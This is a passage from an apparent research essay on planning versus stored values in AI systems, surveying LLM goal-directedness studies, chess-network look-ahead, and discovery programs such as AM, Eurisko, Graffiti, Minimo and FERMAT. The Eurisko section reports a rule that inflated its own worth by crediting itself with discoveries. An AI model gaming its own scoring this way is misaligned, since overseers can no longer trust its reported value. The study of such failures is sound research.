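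They tested eight models from early 2025 or earlier on tasks with simulated blocks, and estimated each model's abilities from its performance on separate parts of the task. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. All of them measured a block's height fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went on to build a poor tower. Telling a model that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance, and telling it to "really go for it" raised it, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

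This score measures how fully a system applies itself to a goal that someone has given it. A system that acts out of habit could score 1 if its habits suited the task.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues came closer to a devaluation test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The model mostly ignored the useless key, so its behaviour did respond to what the key was for, but picking it up in the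 remaining runs looks like the effect of a stored value.

Asking a model what it prefers gives weaker evidence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the rest with 94% accuracy on average.

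They then gave each model writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing the promised outcome. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. So a model can rank outcomes coherently without working visibly better for the ones it ranks highly.

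In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goals can be inferred from behaviour at all, because such methods have trouble with vague goals and uncertainty. Arghal and colleagues take this as a reason to examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

### Planning inside chess networks

A conventional chess program searches through possible moves and replies, as AlphaZero does. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, showed how well a network can play without this search. They took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these roughly 15 billion estimates. To play, the network scores each legal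 move and picks the one with the highest score.

It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. It was still weaker than the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. In a tournament among programs, it rated 2299 and Stockfish rated 2711.

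The network's play may still have depended on planning rather than on stored values alone, because "without search" means only that no separate program tried out sequences of moves. The network could have looked ahead internally while it computed its scores. It could also have compressed the results of Stockfish's searches into quick judgements, in which case Stockfish had done the planning earlier. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well the network played, and its play fits either explanation.

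Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a search with a network that proposes moves, but they studied the network alone. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a second board with a small change that spoiled the winning move, such as removing a piece. Then they ran the network on the original board but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the changed board.

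The square where the player's following move would land mattered far more than most. Replacing the network's activity at that square in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct move, on average, by enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, would typically take it down only to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the player's following move from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

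Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were faint at that distance and depended heavily on the type of position. The network also considered more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one winning line, the network often switched to another. This disruption resembles a devaluation test carried out inside the network, and a stored preference for one move wouldn't obviously produce the switch.

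The training method also does not reveal what a network does internally. Two groups studied networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The networks had learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which one might expect to produce stored values. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found signs of a search that works forwards and backwards at once and evaluates plans as it forms them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Their network stores future pushes as activity at locations on the board, extends paths of pushes from both the boxes and the targets, and cuts back a path that fails so that another can form.

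However, finding a planner inside a system isn't enough to predict what the system will choose. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles that Leela's middle layers solved but its final output got wrong. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safer moves, and many of the correct moves were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network's activity away from safer moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way.

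A system for choosing mathematical questions could fail similarly. It might work out that a question no longer leads to useful results but choose it anyway, because a learned preference for that area outweighs the calculation. Its choice would then look habitual in a devaluation test, even though it had done the planning.

The chess results also complicate the claim in *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* that positional judgement is a pruning mechanism and not a search, because in Leela, at least, a judgement made in a single pass can include a kind of search. The claim may still describe how positional judgement feels to a strong player.

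### A devaluation test for mathematical questions

A mathematical version could start with short descriptions of twenty open questions, written around newly invented definitions so that no survey article covers them. Each description would include what an answer would help to prove. The system would rank the questions, then divide 100 hours of computing time among them. Zhou and Ackerman's result is the reason for the second task, since a stated ranking may not influence what a system does.

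Suppose one question, Q, matters mainly as a missing step towards a larger conjecture. In a fresh session, the system gets the same descriptions and a report that somebody has found a counterexample to that conjecture. The report doesn't mention Q. In a control session, the counterexample refutes a conjecture unrelated to any of the twenty questions. This control serves the same purpose as the rats' free food, because it shows how much any bad news changes the ranking. If Q drops six places in the first session and one in the control, the effect of refuting the larger conjecture is five places.

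The experimenter would give no feedback and do no retraining between sessions, just as Adams and Dickinson withheld the food. Afterwards, the experimenter should ask the system whether the conjecture still stands and what Q was for. If the system failed to demote Q and also gets these answers wrong, the failure shows misunderstanding rather than habit. The experimenter would also need to repeat each session with the questions in a different order, because language models can be sensitive to order.

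If a system understood the news but kept Q's ranking the same, it would seem either to be choosing by stored values or to have planned and had something else override the plan. A fall in Q's ranking is harder to interpret.

### The problem of imitated planning

An imitator that has read about mathematicians abandoning programmes could demote Q too, without ranking any outcomes of its own.

The two-step task is a close parallel from psychology that separates planning from stored values in people. A person picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally to the other's. Suppose option 1 leads to the second stage that normally follows option 2, and a reward appears there. Someone relying on stored values returns to option 1 because a reward followed it, while a planner switches to option 2 because it is more likely to lead back to the reward. *Process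 Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that researchers trained Centaur, a language model, on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 experiments. Centaur can also perform the two-step task.

Some people mostly plan in this task, some mostly repeat choices that were rewarded, and others mix the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, notes that the model reproduced this whole range when it made its own choices. It reproduced people's habits as well as their planning, which suggests that it has learned what people choose, although judged by these results alone it plans about as much as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

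Imitation can break down, though, when a model has to make a whole sequence of sensible choices, which is harder than predicting a person's next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a choice between two slot machines, in which the machine that had been paying out stopped paying. In some runs the model kept choosing the old machine between 40% and 60% of the time, apparently switching at random.

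Variations on the mathematical test could exploit such weaknesses. Two sets of descriptions might use nearly the same words but differ in one logical link. In the first, Q is useful only through the refuted conjecture. In the second, Q also supplies a lemma for a conjecture that still stands. A system reacting to the negative wording would demote Q in both, while one that followed the consequences would demote it only in the first. The experimenter could then lengthen the chain between Q and the refuted conjecture. If the system still responds correctly through four links of unfamiliar mathematics, habit becomes a less plausible explanation.

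An experimenter could also vary the size of the loss, lowering problem B's value in small steps to see when the system switches to problem C. With the numbers in the earlier example, a planner should switch once B's value drops below 15, since 0.1 × 15 − 1 equals C's 0.5. Raising the value of a neglected question would be useful too, because the system couldn't rely on stories about abandoned programmes.

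Giving the same descriptions to mathematicians would also help, because they presumably stay with some questions after the reason for pursuing them has gone. Where their choices differ from the calculated ones, a system that imitates them should choose as they do. A system that chooses differently may just be a poor imitator, so the difference is evidence of planning only if it shifts toward the calculated choices.

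A more radical test would devalue the outcome without using words. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes having a model move through a maze while the experimenter pushes its internal activity in a positive direction when it reaches gold and a negative one when it reaches mould, with no feedback in text. Later the experimenter reverses the two and checks whether the model now seeks the mould. The model never reads any bad news, so it can't be copying a reaction to it. But the reversal involves new training in the maze, so stored values could change too. Adams and Dickinson's rats learned to dislike the food in a separate phase, without the lever. A closer equivalent would be to pair gold with the negative push outside the maze, then test whether the model stops heading for gold inside it.

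Experimenters could also examine the model's internal activity, as Jenner and colleagues did, to see whether the model represents Q's lost use and whether altering that representation changes the ranking. This is harder in a language model. Arghal and colleagues could predict the model's next move from its activity 66% of the time, against 25% by chance, and its next five moves 7% of the time, against 0.1%. But replacing parts of this activity changed the model's choices only when done in every layer at once.

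These variations expose shallow imitation better than thorough imitation. To copy a planner in a situation that no planner has written about, a system has to do the planner's reasoning itself. It is then really planning, but it is still unclear whose ranking of outcomes it is following. The earlier comparison, in which a system ranks problems for number theory and then for topology, would help here. An experimenter could strengthen it by devaluing a different outcome under each aim and adding a session with no aim specified. If no preference persists across the sessions, the system is planning only for the aims it is given.

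## AM, Eurisko and Graffiti: choosing by hand-written rules

Experimenters have to infer how a rat or a language model chooses. Early discovery programs are easier to study because people wrote their rules for choosing by hand and published many of them. The best known is AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford for his doctorate. In his thesis, *AM* (1976), Lenat observed that solving a given problem is usually easier than proposing a new one that is both interesting and manageable, and he wanted a program that could propose such problems. AM was given no target. It defined concepts, looked for examples of them and conjectured relations between them, but it did not prove anything.

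### How AM chose its next task

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly kinds of collection and operations on them, and about 250 rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics. The starting concepts did not include numbers. Each concept was a record with a numerical rating of its worth and slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them blank. A typical task was to fill in or check one slot of one concept. Thousands of such tasks were possible at any moment, and a typical run could carry out about 200.

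A task reached AM's list, the agenda, only if a heuristic proposed it and attached a reason with a rating. One heuristic, for example, responded to a concept with very few examples by proposing to generalise it, since a less restrictive concept might be more interesting. AM always took the task with the highest priority:

priority = (√(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

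The Rs are the ratings of the reasons, and the first factor can't exceed 1. Lenat's example is the task of checking examples of prime numbers, which has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor is 0.648. The action has a worth of 100, the slot 700 and the concept, primes, 800, so the second factor is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630, and the priority is about 408. If primes had a worth of only 100, as they did when AM first defined them, the priority would be about 181.

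AM couldn't interpret its reasons, though some of them read like planning. Each was a string of English with a number attached, and AM could at most check whether two strings matched. One was that AM had failed to find examples of set-union for lack of examples of sets, which makes finding sets sound like a subgoal.

AM also calculated each rating only once, when a heuristic proposed the task, and then kept the number without the formula. Lenat points out that a rating could therefore become outdated. For example, a task may be on the agenda because AM has few examples of some concept. If other tasks then produce plenty of examples, the reason no longer holds, but its rating stays the same. A devaluation test is meant to detect such outdated values, and AM would fail it. The ratings were stored values, and so were the worths of concepts. Lenat set the worths of the starting concepts by hand,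 and heuristics raised or lowered them as results came in.

### From sets to primes

Lenat published a task-by-task trace of one good run, in which the path to numbers began with equality. AM tested whether randomly chosen objects were equal, and they hardly ever were. In an example with lists, 2 pairs out of 244 matched, few enough to trigger the heuristic about rare examples. AM then generalised equality into several looser relations, one of which held whenever two collections were the same size.

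Canonize, one of AM's starting operations, took a strict relation and a looser one and built a standard form for objects. Two objects satisfied the looser relation exactly when their standard forms satisfied the strict one. Given equality and same-size, Canonize replaced every element of a collection with the symbol T. Any collection of three things became (T T T), and the person watching the run renamed these standard forms "Numbers".

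AM arrived at arithmetic by applying the old operations to the new objects. Merging (T T) with (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which is addition. Replacing each T in one number with a copy of another number, then merging the copies, gives multiplication. Another heuristic was to invert interesting operations, and the inverse of multiplication lists the ways to factor a number. For 12 these are 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. Merging a number's factorizations produced the concept of its divisors.

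AM then applied a heuristic about extreme cases, which defined new concepts for inputs that give unusually small or otherwise special results under an operation. It looked for numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. It found none with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one divisor. Numbers with two divisors are the primes, but at this stage AM had no particular use for them and gave them a worth of 100.

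AM raised the worth of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600 because of a pattern it found in numbers with three divisors, such as 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. It checked which other concepts 49 belonged to, then tested whether its other examples of numbers with three divisors belonged to them too. All the examples were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM put the chance of coincidence below 0.001.

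None of these steps used information about what primes would be useful for. AM could measure rarity, extremeness and unexpected agreement at the time. They are present features, like the link between two fields in the earlier example.

AM rated importance in the same way. It conjectured that every number greater than 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It printed that the first might be very useful and the second would be "cute but useless". Both ratings came from a note that a heuristic had attached to primes when AM defined them. Because primes arose from divisors, the note marked conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division as natural and useful, whereas Goldbach's conjecture links them to addition.

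This was quite a good forecast. Mathematicians use unique factorisation constantly, and much less follows from Goldbach's conjecture. But Viggo Brun developed his sieve, an influential method in number theory, partly by working on that conjecture. AM's rule couldn't account for the value of methods that come from attempting a problem.

AM was worse at choosing which ideas to drop. It defined exponentiation but abandoned it after finding no obvious properties, and Lenat lists it among the missing ideas that stopped AM's progress in number theory. AM also abandoned the numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. When a user repeated the session and told AM to keep studying these numbers, it found that the odd ones are exactly the numbers 2 + p, where p is a prime.

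### What AM found and where it stalled

By the end of a run, AM had about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. The successes included de Morgan's laws for sets, the arithmetic operations, square roots and primes. AM also picked out numbers with unusually many divisors, which were new to Lenat, though Ramanujan had studied them in 1915. When Lenat added some basic ideas of plane geometry but no new heuristics, AM defined congruent and similar triangles.

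Lenat also changed how AM chose its tasks. The major discoveries took about three times as long when he set all the starting worths to 200, and also when he had AM pick at random from the top 20 tasks. In another test, he set the starting worths to 200, never let AM discard a task, and had it pick at random from the whole agenda. This slowed AM by a factor of roughly 100 or more. Ranking the good tasks exactly therefore mattered much less than avoiding poor ones. A single starting concept could matter even more, since AM never reached numbers without equality.

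AM's results worsened as it moved further from sets. Its most useful heuristics were about particular kinds of concept, and it couldn't write good ones for the concepts it invented, so it ended up handling numbers with rules meant for objects in general. Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight", which is close to the earlier rejoinder that taste is a summary of past consequences. AM's decline gives some support to the idea that such taste becomes less useful in new areas. The support is limited because AM was also running out of memory, and because its heuristics were nearly all fixed, whereas a mathematician's taste keeps changing with experience.

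### Eurisko: letting rules alter rules

Lenat's remedy, described in his *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), was a planned successor, Eurisko, that would work on its own heuristics. AM's heuristics were program code, which other heuristics couldn't easily inspect. Eurisko would store each heuristic as a concept with slots, so that the heuristics for developing concepts could also develop heuristics. For instance, Eurisko could apply the heuristic about rare examples to a heuristic whose conditions hardly ever held, and propose a version that applied more often.

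This proved much harder than he expected. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that small changes to a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful one, but small changes to a useful heuristic almost never did. Eurisko did better after Lenat designed a language for heuristics that spread each rule over dozens of small slots.

Eurisko could also change its own rules, which could make their stored values unreliable. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Eurisko favoured rules with a high worth, and this one could raise its worth without finding anything. Lenat had to put part of the code where the rules couldn't modify it.

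### How much the programmer had already chosen

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether AM's results came from the simple process that Lenat described. They argued that his thesis presents AM as a uniform set of general rules under a simple control scheme, but that its detailed descriptions don't match this. Some rules contain vague terms that the thesis never defines, and some important steps seem to depend on special-purpose procedures. A reader therefore can't tell how much of a discovery was already in the code.

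Parts of the thesis support them. Lenat says he could not trace what each heuristic contributed, because many were interwoven in large pieces of program. He also says that AM worked by itself in its best run, but the trace shows that the user supplied faster methods for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors. Lenat describes the Canonize operation in general terms, but AM needed just such an operation to turn same-size into numbers, and he had included it from the start. He acknowledges that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" the discoveries.

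Lenat and Brown replied by giving much of the credit to the programming language, Lisp. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs and made new concepts largely by altering those programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that simple alterations often produce something meaningful.

For example, a natural way to define equality of lists in Lisp is that two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and their remainders are equal by the same definition. Deleting the comparison of first elements leaves a program that goes through both lists and checks only whether they end together, which is same-size, the relation that led to numbers. Deleting the comparison of remainders instead leaves a program that compares only first elements, and the trace shows that AM produced that relation too.

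On this account, AM's heuristics chose from a pool already unusually rich in good concepts. The random-agenda test suggests their choices still mattered, since AM became far slower without them. But nobody established how much of AM's success came from the heuristics and how much from the pool. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because no follow-up studies explained why it succeeded and failed where it did.

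### Graffiti and the Dalmatian heuristic

In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, developed Graffiti, a program with a narrower task. It looked for inequalities between concepts that mathematicians already used. It worked mostly in graph theory, where a graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. The independence number of a graph, α, is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. The matching number, μ, is the size of the largest set of edges, no two of which share an endpoint.

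A program can calculate many such quantities for a few hundred graphs and test which inequalities hold for all of them. Davila (2023), in *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI*, notes that this can produce millions of candidates, so the hard part is deciding which ones are worth calling conjectures. Fajtlowicz's best-known answer is the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps a new inequality only if it improves on all the earlier ones for at least one graph in the collection.

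Suppose the collection contains three graphs with four vertices each. In the star, one vertex has an edge to each of the other three. In the path, the vertices form a line, and in the complete graph, every pair has an edge. The program searches for upper bounds on α. Here n is the number of vertices, and δ is the smallest number of edges at any vertex.

| Graph | α | n − δ | n − 1 | n − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
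| Star | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Path | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

All three bounds are true for these graphs. If the program processes them from left to right, it keeps α ≤ n − δ because there is nothing to compare it with. It rejects α ≤ n − 1 because that bound is never lower than n − δ. It keeps α ≤ n − μ because that bound gives 2 for the path, where n − δ gives 3. The new bound is worse for the complete graph, but the program keeps any bound that is lower than the ones it already has for at least one graph.

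Davila's slightly different version of the condition requires the new inequality to be an equality for some graph where no earlier one was. The two versions agree here but can differ. For example, α is 2 for a cycle of five vertices, so a bound of 3 improves on a bound of 4 without being exact.

The heuristic compares the consequences of accepting an inequality, but only for graphs already in the table. It does not represent who might use the inequality, what it might help to prove or whether anybody will try to prove it. It also learns nothing about what mathematicians value, unlike later systems that learn a measure of interestingness.

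### TxGraffiti and what mathematicians proved

Randy Davila's TxGraffiti, which dates from about 2016, fits bounds to its table directly. It picks a target quantity and a second quantity, plots each graph as a point, and looks for a straight line that lies on or above all the points and touches as many as possible. The number of points the line touches is called the touch number. The version in Davila's paper removes any conjecture that is a special case of a more general one, sorts the rest by touch number and shows the user the top of the list. It doesn't use the Dalmatian heuristic.

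For example, the cycles with four, five and six vertices and the complete graph with four have matching numbers (μ) of 2, 2, 3 and 2, and independence numbers (α) of 2, 2, 3 and 1. The line α = μ lies on or above all four points and touches three of them, so the program would propose α ≤ μ with a touch number of 3.

TxGraffiti proposed this, at first for graphs with exactly three edges at each vertex, and in a later version for all regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of edges. Several mathematicians thought it was either obviously false or already known. According to Davila, it was neither, and he proved it with Yair Caro and Ryan Pepper.

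A short proof is possible. In a largest set of vertices with no edges between them, any k vertices have rk edges, all leading outside the set. No outside vertex can receive more than r of these edges, so the k vertices have at least k neighbours. By Hall's theorem, a standard result from 1935, every vertex in the set can then be paired with a different neighbour. These pairs form a matching with α edges, so μ is at least α. The proof needs no modern mathematics, so much of the contribution was asking the question.

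The original Graffiti had a similar success with the residue, a number that depends only on how many edges each vertex has. To find it, sort these counts from largest to smallest, delete the first, d, subtract 1 from each of the next d, and repeat until only zeros remain. The residue is the number of zeros. The star has the counts 3, 1, 1, 1, which become 0, 0, 0 after one step, so its residue is 3. Graffiti conjectured that α is always at least as large as the residue. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) reports that one team proved this in 1991 and two others found independent proofs.

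Davila and colleagues also list nine theorems that began as TxGraffiti conjectures. Several concern the zero forcing number, which describes how colour spreads through a graph under a simple rule and has applications to monitoring power grids. Other conjectures have not been proved. One, from 2017, is that the zero forcing number of a connected graph is at most α + 1 if no vertex has more than three edges, except for the complete graph with four vertices. Mathematicians had proved special cases by 2025, but the general statement was still open.

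### The selection that people did

These results count against the claim that choosing questions well requires a representation of what the answers will lead to. Graffiti and TxGraffiti had no such representation, and mathematicians published work on the programs' questions. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the choosing the programs did.

People did much of the choosing beforehand. They filled the table mostly with quantities that mathematicians already cared about, sometimes for practical reasons. A simple, exact inequality between two such quantities has a good chance of interesting somebody, however it was produced. Davila recommends filling the collection with special counterexamples and interesting families from the literature rather than just making it large. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network also depended on earlier work, in its case Stockfish's searches.

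People also did some of the choosing after the program had run. Davila and colleagues say that collaborators tested conjectures, found counterexamples and helped to shape the program's criteria, and they call human insight the driving force. They picked the four open problems in their paper from hundreds of conjectures, partly for their "structural appeal". The nine theorems are a sample of the successes, and nobody can calculate a success rate without a count of the conjectures people read and ignored. A fairer test would have graph theorists rate a mix of conjectures that passed the filter and true inequalities that failed it, without knowing which were which.

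The programs also did only part of the work of choosing problems. They selected questions, but they dropped one only if it was false or redundant, not because the effort would be better spent elsewhere. Davila and colleagues hope to automate the whole cycle with one agent that conjectures, another that proves and a third that looks for counterexamples. None of the three would have the job of choosing among problems, which Davila and colleagues did themselves when they picked four out of hundreds.

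## Minimo and FERMAT: learning what to pursue from exploration

Programmers wrote AM's formula for priorities and Graffiti's filter by hand. A system could instead learn what to pursue by trying things and adjusting what it tries next based on the results. Minimo, from 2024, learned to set itself theorems to prove, starting with only axioms. FERMAT, from 2025, is an environment in which a program builds definitions and conjectures, and its builders used it to evolve rules for judging which concepts to develop. Gangloff, by contrast, studies what human mathematicians find interesting so that discovery systems can select for it.

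### How Minimo sets its own problems

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) note that the rules of chess fix the starting position and what counts as winning, but the rules of mathematics don't determine which statement to attempt. They therefore borrow an idea from reinforcement learning called intrinsic motivation, in which a system generates its own goals when nobody supplies any. Their system, Minimo, tries to find statements that it can only just prove.

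Minimo uses one small transformer with about 8.5 million parameters. These start out random, so the network has learned nothing from human text. It proposes conjectures, suggests proof steps and estimates which partial proofs will succeed. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network writes 200 conjectures. An untrained network would write gibberish, so a separate program works out which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement, and the network chooses only among those.
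2. Minimo searches for a proof of each conjecture, using the network to decide which branches of the search to explore.
3. It rates the difficulty of each statement it has proved. The hardest tenth get the label "hard", the easiest half "trivial" and the rest "easy".
4. The network trains on the proofs and on the labelled statements, so that a later request for a hard statement is more likely to produce one.

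The rating depends on how likely the current network was to produce the proof:

difficulty = −log(probability of the proof)

Suppose the network gives the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The whole proof has a probability of 0.01, so its difficulty is 4.6, using natural logarithms. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the difficulty falls to 1.1. A statement that was hard in one round can be trivial in the next, so Minimo has to keep finding harder ones.

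At first, Minimo proved only about 10–20% of its conjectures. Poesia and colleagues found a way for it to learn from the failures too. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but along the way it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as though it had been the goal, and trains on both the statement and its proof. This technique, hindsight relabelling, could extract hundreds of new true statements from a single search.

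### What Minimo learned to ask

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo separately on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), arithmetic and group theory, for five rounds each. In all three, the conjectures it proved became harder. In group theory, for instance, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps in the first round to 5 by the fourth, and the longest from 4 to 9 by the end.

Minimo also improved on human-written problems it had never trained on. These were 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write formal proofs. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 from the axioms, which requires induction on m. Its proof took 12 steps in the inductive case, compared with 7 in a human's proof.

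Without hindsight relabelling, the conjectures became easy and stayed that way. In arithmetic, the proportion of them that Minimo proved rose sharply, because it was adding irrelevant assumptions to trivial conclusions, often 0 = 0. Judged by success rate alone, this version would have seemed to be doing better.

Even the full version didn't develop much taste. In the last round on group theory, this conjecture needed the longest proof:

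if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Here e is the identity element. Multiplying any element by e leaves that element unchanged, so both sides equal e. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't add definitions or lemmas to its library, so every proof starts from the axioms. Under those conditions, making a statement harder usually meant making it longer.

### Adding lemmas and variety

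Several researchers worked on these weaknesses in 2026. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an agent that does grow its library. The agent works in propositional logic, with three axioms and one rule of inference, and starts by combining these at random. It then uses each theorem it reaches as a goal for later attempts and trains on the steps that led there.

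After each round of training, the agent picks theorems to keep as lemmas. It discards special cases of other theorems, then ranks the rest by its estimated chance of proving them again:

estimated chance = (successful attempts + 1) / (attempts + 2)

If the agent has succeeded in one of eight attempts at a theorem, its estimated chance of success is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a theorem where it has succeeded in seven of eight. The agent prefers the harder theorem because a lemma saves more work when its proof is hard to find.

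The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved benchmark problems written by people. Its lemmas also helped language models prove more when Ota and colleagues included them in the prompt, which is evidence that they were useful beyond the agent that chose them. But propositional logic is an unusually easy place to look for useful theorems, since a machine can settle any statement by checking a finite table of cases. The selection rule also doesn't count how often later proofs use a lemma, so a theorem could rank highly just because the agent had reached it by luck.

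A larger lemma library isn't necessarily more useful. *DreamProver* (2026) describes an agent that abstracts and prunes lemmas while solving problems set by others. It cites an analysis of an earlier system, Lego-Prover, which, after controlling for computing budget, found no clear evidence that the system reused its lemmas effectively.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, address the preference for longer statements over deeper ones. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if any prover of a given kind would succeed on both about equally often. A conjecturer that moves at random between linked theorems can supply training problems. If the network is well connected and some other assumptions about training hold, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially.

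But those theorems could all be slightly different sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the prover can prove. If one prover can prove six theorems from the same cluster and another can prove three from each of two clusters, the second will usually have more theorems within reach. They propose a conjecturer that favours this kind of variety, which should reduce repetition but doesn't guarantee that the theorems are interesting.

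STP, a 2025 system, begins with pretrained language models and uses heuristic filters to remove inelegant conjectures, so people still had to supply some of the judgment about which conjectures to pursue.

### States, actions and rewards in FERMAT

Minimo chooses statements but can't invent concepts. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents FERMAT, which includes both activities. The paper describes theory-building in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward.

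FERMAT's state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems so far, with arrows showing which entries were built from which. Nine kinds of action create definitions and four create conjectures. Two more call an automatic prover to prove or disprove a conjecture. The rules for creating definitions and conjectures follow HR, a theory-building program from around 2000.

For example, the system might begin with the relation x × z = y. One action forms the concept "there is a z that makes this true", which means "x divides y". Another sets x to 2 in that concept, which gives the even numbers. A third counts the values of x that divide each y, which gives the number of divisors, the concept AM used to reach primes. The system can then use its conjecture actions to propose that one concept implies another, that two are equivalent, that a concept has no examples, or that it has only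 the examples on a finite list.

The reward is 1 if the new entry appears on a list of well-known mathematics, and 0 otherwise. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory book. For the finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which ordinary algebra works, it contains 67. FERMAT's explorer is therefore rewarded only for discoveries that people chose in advance, although it doesn't copy mathematicians' choices one by one.

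These rewards are rare, so the explorer also needs guidance between them. An interestingness program takes a concept and the current graph, and returns a number. A fixed procedure uses these numbers to choose what to develop next. The learning problem is to find the program I whose choices collect the most reward:

best I = the I that maximises the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Each R is the reward at one step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

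### Evolving a score

Tsoukalas and colleagues developed EvoAbstract to find such programs. It maintains four populations of short Python programs. In each of 64 rounds, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, receives some of the best programs so far and writes new ones. Each new program then guides FERMAT through 16 trial runs, and the total reward is the score on which it competes with the others. Every eight rounds, the language model also searches the successful programs for reusable pieces and adds them to a library for later programs to call. Without this last step, EvoAbstract is essentially the earlier method FunSearch.

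The table gives the average number of listed entries that FERMAT found in a run of 60 seconds.

| How FERMAT chose | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Concepts built in the fewest steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o programs, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o programs, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
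| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

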